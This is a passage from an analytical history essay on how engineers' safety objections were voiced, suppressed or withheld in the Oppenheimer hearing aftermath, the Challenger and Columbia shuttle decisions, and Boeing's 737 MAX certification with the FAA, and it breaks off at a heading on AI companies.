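In December 2022 the Department of Energy, the Commission's successor, vacated the decision, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said that the Commission had used a "flawed process" that broke its own regulations, and that more evidence of bias had since come to light. She also affirmed Oppenheimer's loyalty, which the board had accepted in 1954. The order could not establish what a fair board would have concluded about his lies about Chevalier.

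### Did later advisers hold back?

Many people at the time expected that the decision against Oppenheimer would silence scientists. Evans feared for the country's scientific development. Bush wrote in June 1954 that stifling opinions could wreck any effort of free men, and would wreck science fastest. The newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted him and an FAS chapter in Illinois, which predicted that physicists would soon face charges of having associated with Oppenheimer.

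These were forecasts, made within weeks of the board's report by people who were angry about it. To confirm them, a historian would need to compare the advice scientists gave before and after 1954, or find later advisers who admitted keeping quiet. The hearing itself is, if anything, evidence against the forecasts. Ten past or present members of the General Advisory Committee and five former commissioners testified, many in Oppenheimer's defence and some bluntly. But they were eminent men with secure positions. A younger physicist whose career depended on a clearance had far more to lose, and had just seen even Oppenheimer lose his.

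Zaidi and Dafoe report that in 1946, after news of Soviet atomic spies, rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate scientists at Oak Ridge, one of the Manhattan Project's main sites. Scientists' support for international control fell. Some may sincerely have changed their minds about the Soviet Union, since the spies were real, but the timing is also consistent with fear of being investigated.

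The earlier scares also make it hard to isolate the effect of the 1954 Oppenheimer hearing, because a scientist who kept quiet in 1955 could have learned to do so long before it. In 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin, and the same year a congressional committee denounced the physicist Edward Condon as a weak link in atomic security. The FBI began investigating Albert Einstein in 1950 and eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on him.

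## The night before the Challenger launch, January 1986

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket motors, learned that a hard freeze was coming to Florida. That evening they advised NASA, their company's customer, not to launch Challenger the next morning. By 11 PM Thiokol's managers had reversed the advice. Challenger took off at 11:38 AM and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Unlike the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb, who had argued for months, the Thiokol engineers had less than nine hours to form, support and deliver their objection.

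President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the accident. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the evening mostly from testimony, which participants gave from memory within weeks of a disaster for which people might blame them. NASA's booster manager told the commission that the agency did not normally record its telephone conferences and that, as far as he knew, nobody had recorded this one.

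### The seals

Thiokol built each motor in segments, which workers in Florida stacked. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it as a backup. When the motor ignited, gas pressure had to push the primary ring into a narrow gap within a fraction of a second. The pressure also bent the joint and widened the gap, after which the secondary ring might no longer seal.

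Cold rubber is hard and slow to spring back. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared sealing a joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring sealed too slowly, hot gas could erode it or leak past it (blow-by) until the backup ring could not seal either.

During the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F. Boisjoly inspected the motors afterwards and found that the grease between the rings was black "just like coal". For the Challenger launch, forecasters expected an air temperature of 26°F, and Thiokol estimated that the O-rings would be at about 29°F.

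### What Thiokol told NASA

Thiokol dealt with the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama responsible for the shuttle's rockets. The two Marshall managers in charge interpreted the first call, at 5:45 PM, differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay, while his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Lovingood advised telling Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from another centre, but Reinartz decided not to.

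The second call began at 8:45 PM and connected Utah, Alabama and Florida. This time Thiokol's engineers made their objection clear. They went through their charts, some of them handwritten, and Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, concluded that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data did not support a temperature limit. He also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April. Mulloy later testified that he thought only the people beside him in Florida had heard the remark about April. But the day before his testimony, Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who had been in Utah,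 had described the remark to the Rogers Commission.

Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching, given the engineers' advice. His answer was enough to stop the launch if Hardy meant what he had said. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues.

### The caucus

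The caucus, planned for five minutes, lasted thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, opened by saying a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson walked up the table, put a pad of paper in front of the managers and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he was not getting through.

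Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four vice presidents, Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without polling the engineers. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

The four relied on tests in which a ring had still sealed with about three times the worst damage seen in flight, and they expected the secondary ring to seal if the primary did not. Kilminster told the Rogers Commission that this safety factor of three was the only new point in the caucus, and that Thiokol already had the data behind it.

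Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, could not hear any of this. Just before the caucus, he had said that the cold affected the primary ring more than the secondary one, which was already in position to seal. He meant this as a factor in choosing a safe temperature, but Hardy and Mulloy took it as support for launching, and even Boisjoly was briefly confused. McDonald opposed the launch, but when Rogers asked whether he had made that clear, he answered, "I never said I was opposed to the launch."

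### Silence on the line

When the call resumed at about 11 PM, Kilminster read out Thiokol's reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed or had anything to add, and nobody spoke.

The NASA managers had not heard the caucus, so they could not know that Thompson and Boisjoly had opposed the decision to the end. In their testimony, Hardy and Mulloy both cited the absence of dissent. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that everyone had had an opportunity to express their views. In a sense he was right, but an engineer who used that opportunity would have had to contradict four vice presidents in front of their customer. Doing so would have broken at least two of the unspoken rules Detert and Edmondson found among employees.

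The engineers gave different reasons for their silence, but none of them described a fear of being fired. Boisjoly said he had made his case and managers were entitled to decide after hearing it. McDonald assumed that his colleagues in Utah had found something reassuring in the data. Russell had expected the vice presidents to ask the engineers for their votes during the caucus, and remembered "wondering if I would have the courage" to say no. When nobody asked him, he felt there was nothing more to say. He also testified that he had thought the launch riskier but had not seen "a dangerous concern".

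NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster did. While they waited for the fax, McDonald told Reinartz and Mulloy that he would cancel the launch for three reasons: the O-rings, the ice on the launch pad, and the storm keeping the ships from recovering the boosters. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched. They replied that these were not his problems but that they would pass on his concerns. Mulloy then discussed the ships and the ice with Aldrich by telephone. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that matter resolved at his level.

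Senior officials heard little or nothing of the disagreement. At 5 AM Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the matter was settled. Lucas understood that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. The four officials above or beside Mulloy and Reinartz in the launch chain, including Aldrich, testified that they had known nothing of Thiokol's objections. Lucas said he would have objected himself if he had known that almost all the engineers were opposed, and the launch director said NASA would not have launched. Both statements were easy to make after the accident, but Hardy had said during the call that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so a clear "no" at 11 PM would have had a good chance of stopping the countdown.

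Another contractor softened its objection the same morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice from the launch pad might damage it, though ice did not cause the accident. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 AM meeting, one of them said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this to mean a small extra risk, and did not hear a request to stop. The Rogers Commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for going ahead.

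### The burden of proof

At an ordinary readiness review, a contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly. McDonald said Marshall was very critical at these reviews and questioned him about even minor defects, and he approved of this. On 27 January, he said, Thiokol had to prove that its motor was *not* ready. Boisjoly and Russell said the same. So did Lund, who had changed his vote: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

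Inconclusive evidence stops a launch if NASA requires proof of safety, but not if it requires proof of danger. Thiokol's fax listed the fact that the temperature data were "not conclusive" among its points in support of launching, although two hours earlier the same uncertainty had been a reason to wait.

The engineers also could not have proved that the launch was unsafe. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the six joints of this type on Challenger held. An engineer who had predicted the night before that the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them. The engineers could reasonably claim only that the cold had made failure too likely.

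Whether a risk of disaster justifies a delay depends on how much harm the delay would do. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as waiting a few days, NASA should wait whenever the cold adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The delay might have been short. McDonald had suggested moving the launch to the afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50°F, but was told that weather at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic ruled it out. A Marshall official expected morning temperatures in the fifties by Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

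Mulloy denied to the Rogers Commission that anyone had reversed the burden of proof. He said he tested every conclusion his contractors brought him, and would have questioned Thiokol if it had recommended launching on such weak data. But in his account of Kilminster's later recommendation to launch, Mulloy said he asked for a copy of the reasons, and did not describe testing them as he had tested Thiokol's earlier reasons for not launching.

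### A weak case for a correct conclusion

The engineers' argument also had gaps. When NASA asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get better data on how cold rubber springs back. The second-worst case of blow-by in these joints had happened on one of the warmest launches, at 75°F, and small-scale tests at 30°F had shown no blow-by. Russell agreed with the recommendation to wait but found Mulloy's case against it "very logical".

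The choice of 53°F was also awkward because it was the temperature of the flight with the worst blow-by. The engineers seemed to be treating their most alarming result as their safety limit. Neil Armstrong, the Commission's vice chairman, asked Lund why he had not chosen 57 or 62.

Thiokol had a simpler argument against launching. Lund testified that the company had never fired a full-scale motor below 40°F, and the forecast was far below that. McDonald made this argument to the NASA managers in Florida, but during the caucus, when his colleagues in Utah could not hear him. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was still 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because that much propellant would stay warm for days while the joints froze. He may not have won the argument, but it did not require him to defend the 53°F threshold.

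The most useful evidence was in the flight records. During the call, people mainly compared the damaged flights at 53°F and 75°F, which made temperature look unimportant. The Rogers Commission later plotted all seven flights with O-ring damage by temperature and still saw no clear pattern. The link between cold and damage appeared only when the Commission added the flights without damage.

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage | Share damaged |
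|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

The damaged flights alone split four to three between cold and warm. The undamaged ones show that nearly all the warm launches had gone well and none of the cold ones had. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300. (This slightly flatters the case, since the Commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the results.)

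In his testimony, Lund cited undamaged flights as evidence against a temperature effect. He said that ten motors between the two temperatures had shown no blow-by, some only a few degrees warmer than the worst one. He left out erosion, which the Commission counted as damage.

Neither Thiokol nor NASA had done this analysis before the launch. The engineers' objection failed partly because managers overrode it, but also because nobody had made the best case for it. The analysis would have given the engineers an answer when NASA asked for data, and Mulloy could not so easily have said that blow-by was unrelated to temperature. It would not have told them what would happen at 29°F, which was 24 degrees colder than any previous flight.

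### Pressure from a customer, or damage that had become normal

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol's contract was coming up for renewal, and NASA was asking other companies whether they could supply some of the motors. McDonald, Boisjoly and Russell all testified that they had felt pressure or sensed it in the room.

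Mulloy gave two reasons for doubting that commercial pressure mattered. Thiokol was NASA's only supplier of these motors, so NASA would have to renew the contract. Thiokol would also pay a $10 million penalty, and lose other fees, if a motor caused a disaster. The first reason is fairly strong, though a second supplier could still have taken part of the business. The second is weaker than it sounds. A manager who thought the launch had a 1 in 100 chance of failing would put the expected loss from the penalty at only $100,000, whereas opposing the launch was certain to displease NASA, whose managers were on the telephone.

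Kilminster said he had not felt much pressure to change his mind, and Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Both would have found it hard to admit otherwise. Lund's explanation was less defensive, and it shows how a trusted customer can change a supplier's advice without making threats. He said he had "great confidence" in the people at NASA after working with them for years, and that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed.

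The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known alternative account in a 1996 book on the launch. She argued that managers and engineers on both sides had mostly followed the rules, and that the problem was what the rules had come to allow. She called the process the "normalization of deviance". As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises it, people gradually redefined an abnormal result as normal, in a culture of production pressure, obedience to hierarchy and rule-following.

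Much of the testimony suggests that NASA and Thiokol had become used to O-ring damage. Mulloy said that they had been flying with a known condition in the joints since the shuttle's second flight. After the damage of January 1985, Thiokol told him that the next flight might suffer the same damage but was acceptable to launch. Marshall no longer logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it was not reported to Aldrich. In July 1985 Marshall placed a formal launch constraint on the joint, which Mulloy waived for six consecutive flights. NASA had also stopped classifying the secondary ring as a dependable backup in 1982, yet Mulloy still relied on it, as did Thiokol in its fax. To people with this history, a sudden limit of 53°F looked strange, and an argument without numbers did not meet the standard they were used to.

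Others put more blame on the people who made those decisions. After its own inquiry in 1986, the House Committee on Science and Technology thought the basic problem was years of poor technical judgement by senior people at NASA and its contractors, and that the Rogers Commission had overemphasised communication. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, also disputes this emphasis and complains that later writers mostly repeated it. Officials at NASA headquarters had already received a briefing on the O-rings in August 1985.

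Not everyone had come to see the deviance as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The call was also unusual. Mulloy could not remember any other time a contractor had advised against a launch and then changed its mind, and Thompson could not immediately recall Thiokol's managers overruling its engineers before.

Vaughan's account better explains why NASA found the objection so unconvincing and why the shuttle was still flying with these joints. It explains less well why Lund recommended against the launch at about 10 PM and for it at 11. In that hour he learned what his customer thought, and his superior told him to think like a manager, but no rule or safety standard changed.

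### What NASA changed, and Columbia

The Rogers Commission recommended a new joint, an independent safety office reporting to the head of NASA, a policy on waiving launch constraints, and recordings of the main launch meetings. NASA redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and set up a safety office at headquarters. Shuttle flights resumed in September 1988.

On 1 February 2003, 87 missions after Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance problem.

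NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) concluded that this was inaccurate. The new safety office also lacked the direct authority the Rogers Commission had wanted, and safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*, the Board found a rigid culture that stifled dissent and said the lessons of Challenger had been "undone over time".

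The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's chapter comparing the two accidents strongly supports Vaughan's theory, but she wrote most of it, so it is not independent confirmation. The Board's findings about Columbia's flight are stronger evidence. Engineers studying the foam strike wanted photographs of the wing in orbit. Managers asked them to show that the pictures were essential, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. The Board observed that the engineers once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

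Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers on the team, wrote but did not send an email calling the refusal to seek photographs wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command, and that after raising the matter once he would defer to management, much as Boisjoly had. Other engineers on the team said that colleagues and managers might have ridiculed them for pressing the point.

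## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration over the 737 MAX

Boeing dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration over the 737 MAX airliner for more than five years, but some of its engineers' most important doubts never reached the agency. The Thiokol engineers, by contrast, raised their objection with NASA even though they had only a few hours to do so.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether airliners may fly in the United States, certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly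 until the pilots lost control.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The committee report's main facts mostly agree with those in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which Boeing admitted deceiving part of the FAA.

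### Two decisions and a discount

Boeing needed decisions from two separate groups at the FAA. One decided whether the aircraft was safe enough to certify. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the previous model needed before they could fly the MAX. Separate teams at Boeing supplied the two groups with information.

The FAA grades this training from Level A, the lightest, to Level E. Boeing wanted Level B, which a pilot could finish in a few hours on a computer or tablet. At Level D, which generally required a full-flight simulator, airlines would have had to pay for machines costing millions of dollars each and take pilots off paying flights to use them. Light training therefore gave airlines that already flew 737s a strong reason to buy the MAX instead of its Airbus rival.

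In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, its first American customer for the MAX. The contract required Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Thiokol's managers may also have felt pressure from a customer, but Boeing's financial penalty was written into a contract. By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on another 191, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and about $390 million.

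Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In July 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on the matter, the company announced that experienced 737 pilots would not need a simulator course. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, led the team that briefed the Aircraft Evaluation Group. That December he wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders".

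### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made the nose pitch up during a sharp, corkscrew-like turn at high speed. Airliners do not normally make such turns, but the FAA requires acceptable handling in them. Boeing created MCAS to correct this. When a sensor on the fuselage showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, the software moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

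During a simulator test in November 2012, MCAS activated when it should not have, and the Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing shared it with the FAA, and Boeing said no rule had required it to do so.

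In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". The description was arguably accurate, but Boeing chose it to reduce the FAA's scrutiny.

At a briefing in June 2015, Forkner and his colleagues told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in high-speed turns, which was still true then.

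On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, because the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. MCAS had originally worked between about 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound, but the new version could work from 0.2, which covered nearly the whole flight, including just after takeoff and before landing. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, believing that MCAS still had its original design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

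On 16 August the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally approved Level B training, assuming the aircraft's systems would not change significantly. On 15 November Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told either of them. A senior engineer then confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could activate outside high-speed turns.

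Until then, the two pilots had given the FAA outdated information in good faith, and the Department of Justice's case concerned what they did next. When an official from the Aircraft Evaluation Group asked about the simulator session, Forkner did not mention the change. A week after the session, Boeing returned the group's draft training report with MCAS deleted, saying it was "outside normal operating envelope". Forkner asked again for the deletion in January 2017. The final report, published that July, specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. The airlines' manuals and training materials also left it out.

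According to The Columbian, a newspaper in Washington state, a review by the transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA's test pilots had known about the change, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment had not.

| FAA staff | What they had to judge | Knew before certification that MCAS worked at low speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | How the aircraft flew | Yes |
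| Engineer reviewing the safety assessment | Whether Boeing could oversee approval of the system itself | No |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | How much training pilots needed | No |

### Employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of a modern airliner. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of this work to manufacturers' employees, and regulators in other countries do the same. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, a company sets up an internal unit whose members decide on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules. During the MAX programme these members were called authorised representatives. They knew the aircraft better than most officials could, but they had a conflict of interest because Boeing paid them, much as auditors do when their clients pay them.

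The FAA intended to delegate familiar, low-risk items and review new or critical ones itself. By late 2013 it had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500. The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify the new model's significant features, and Boeing did not include MCAS among them.

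The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four matters on which authorised representatives knew something important and apparently did not tell the FAA:

- One representative agreed in 2013 to the plan to play down MCAS.
- At least four knew that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.
- One raised concerns inside Boeing in June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot. The concerns included repeated activation and faulty sensor readings, which later contributed to both crashes. Boeing's test pilots discounted them.
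- One agreed to wait until 2020 to repair a cockpit alert that should have told pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

Not all of this broke FAA rules. A representative had to judge whether a design complied, and could do so without reporting every concern. The alert was also not officially critical to safety, but Boeing had to install a working one once it was part of the approved design.

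The employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept their concerns from their superiors. At Boeing, several engineers told colleagues or managers what worried them, but the information did not leave the company. After the same test flight in 2016, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input" and end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to the programme's general manager that his "internal warning bells" were going off about production. Encouraging employees to speak to their managers would not have helped the FAA much in these cases, because the FAA needed to hear from the employees directly.

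Information also failed to reach the top of Boeing. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016. He told the House committee's staff that he had not known at the time that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had been slow to respond. Different people at Boeing knew each of these facts, much as in a hidden profile.

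### The survey on undue pressure

In November 2016 Boeing reported on a survey of its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

These figures are worrying, but they do not measure how often managers changed a safety decision. The survey covered representatives in general, not only those who worked on MCAS. Those who responded may have differed from those who did not, and some may have reported ordinary impatience as undue pressure. The figures could also understate the problem, because Boeing was asking its own employees about their fear of reporting, and those most afraid had good reason to give a reassuring answer or none at all.

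Other investigators found the same problem. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle FAA enforcement cases, some of which concerned representatives who had promoted the company's interests instead of the FAA's. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that an international panel criticised "undue pressures" on the representatives. Gates reports that the inspector general's final review described managers pressing for approval without leaving enough time for a proper check.

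### Objections inside the FAA

FAA engineers also had trouble getting their managers to act on objections. FAA specialists thought Boeing had not protected the MAX's rudder cables well enough against debris from a broken engine. They also objected to a change in the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. FAA managers overruled them in both cases.

The specialists had not withheld anything, and a manager may sometimes be right to overrule them, because an engineer who examines one component can always ask for more protection and the manager has to decide how much is enough. Neither dispute concerned MCAS, and neither problem caused the crashes. But if managers repeatedly decide in the manufacturer's favour, their staff may conclude that objecting is pointless.

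A draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff from February 2020 suggests that many had reached that conclusion. Of those who responded, 49% believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason why employees did not report them. Among staff in the aircraft certification service, 56% thought the agency was under too much outside influence and that this was affecting safety. The researchers conducted the survey after both crashes, when morale was probably low, so these views may have been less common in 2016.

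### Deceit or poor communication

The case for poor communication as an explanation is stronger than accounts of the crashes often suggest. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that gaps in communication had made it less effective. Two senior Republicans on the House committee had similarly said that both organisations followed the process and relied on assumptions that now needed review, according to AJOT, a transport trade journal.

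Boeing told some FAA staff about the expansion of MCAS, which it emphasised when it settled the criminal case (AIN, 2021). The Department of Justice agreed, and also said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. A company-wide plan to hide the change from the whole FAA would not have included briefing the agency's test pilots, who could have told their colleagues.

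The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that some of the last flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker version of MCAS because Boeing was still updating the software.

Poor communication does not explain the June 2013 minutes, in which employees chose a description because it would attract less scrutiny. It also does not easily explain the deletion of MCAS from the training report after Forkner's simulator session. A company can also benefit from poor communication without having planned it. If each team answers only the questions its own FAA contacts ask, no official sees the whole system, even if nobody at the company lies.

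The criminal trial did not settle how much of the withholding was deliberate. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud in October 2021, alleging that he had cheated Boeing's airline customers by deceiving the FAA. A judge dismissed two of the six counts, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of the other four in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat.

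The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove fraud beyond reasonable doubt. The Aircraft Evaluation Group may still not have known about the change, but the acquittal is a reason for caution about the Department of Justice's account of why. To avoid prosecution, Boeing accepted that account and agreed not to contradict it in public. The account also served Boeing's interests, because it blamed two technical pilots and cleared senior management. Most likely, Boeing's employees deliberately played down MCAS from 2013, and poor communication by both Boeing and the FAA then hid more than any of them had intended.

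The remedy depends on whether employees meant to deceive. Punishment may deter a technical pilot from hiding a design change, but it cannot make a pilot disclose a change that nobody told them about. To prevent that, Boeing would have needed a reliable way to tell everyone who briefed the regulator about every design change.

### Would disclosure have prevented the crashes?

Boeing's silence was one of several causes of the crashes. Boeing designed software that could act on one faulty sensor, and it assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds. A repair company in Florida had rebuilt the sensor that failed on the Lion Air aircraft. Still, an FAA engineer who knew that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond, and that the software could act over a wider range of speeds, would have had strong grounds to demand a change.

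The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, diagnosed the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the tail controls, which allowed them to land safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew did not learn of it. This suggests that knowing what to do could sometimes have been enough to save an aircraft, even without simulator training.

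In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In January 2019, FAA engineers began their own detailed analysis of MCAS, and several said they were seeing a full picture of it for the first time. They had not finished when a second MAX crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

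Full disclosure in 2016 would probably have helped much more than disclosure in late 2018. Before certification, the FAA could have withheld approval until Boeing changed the design. After the first crash, the FAA had to decide whether to ground hundreds of aircraft that airlines were already using, and it waited for more certainty.

### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information. For any system that can control the aircraft without a command from the pilots, this includes how the system works and how it can fail. The requirement removes Boeing's defence that no rule required it to share the ten-second result. The law also protects direct communication between the FAA and the manufacturers' employees who act on the FAA's behalf, and gives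 the FAA a say in choosing them.

It also increased the penalties for interfering with those employees. Earlier penalties were small. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases involving alleged undue pressure. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have lost more than that on two aircraft under its Southwest contract.

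The problem had continued while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The staff worked for the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, which makes it harder to dismiss criticism of Boeing as a Democratic cause.

The 2020 law created an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture, and the panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against its members, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. A legal right to speak to the FAA therefore could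 not fully protect members who used it. The panel also found that many employees doubted whether Boeing's channels for reporting concerns would keep their names secret.

### The criminal case and oversight in 2026

Under the 2021 agreement Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the families of people who died, and a criminal fine of $243.6 million. The fine equalled what Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine of this size cannot deter by itself unless detection is certain. A company with a one in two chance of escaping detection can expect to keep half of what it gains. The crashes cost Boeing far more than the fine, but someone who conceals a fact to win an approval is unlikely to expect a crash.

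In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a MAX in flight. That May the Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to design and enforce a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. The government then agreed not to prosecute. In November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the case at the government's request, although he disagreed that this served the public interest. Families of the victims challenged the dismissal in a federal appeals court, but at the start of 2026 Boeing had no conviction or pending criminal charge over the MAX.

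The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed the company's authority for three years, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft. The same month, it proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the member thought the aircraft did not meet the standards.

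By June 2026 the FAA had closed 12 of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021. One of the two still open was about the rules for adding new technology to old aircraft models. The other was for the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which had agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report, to document its approvals formally.

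## Staff and outside evaluators at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

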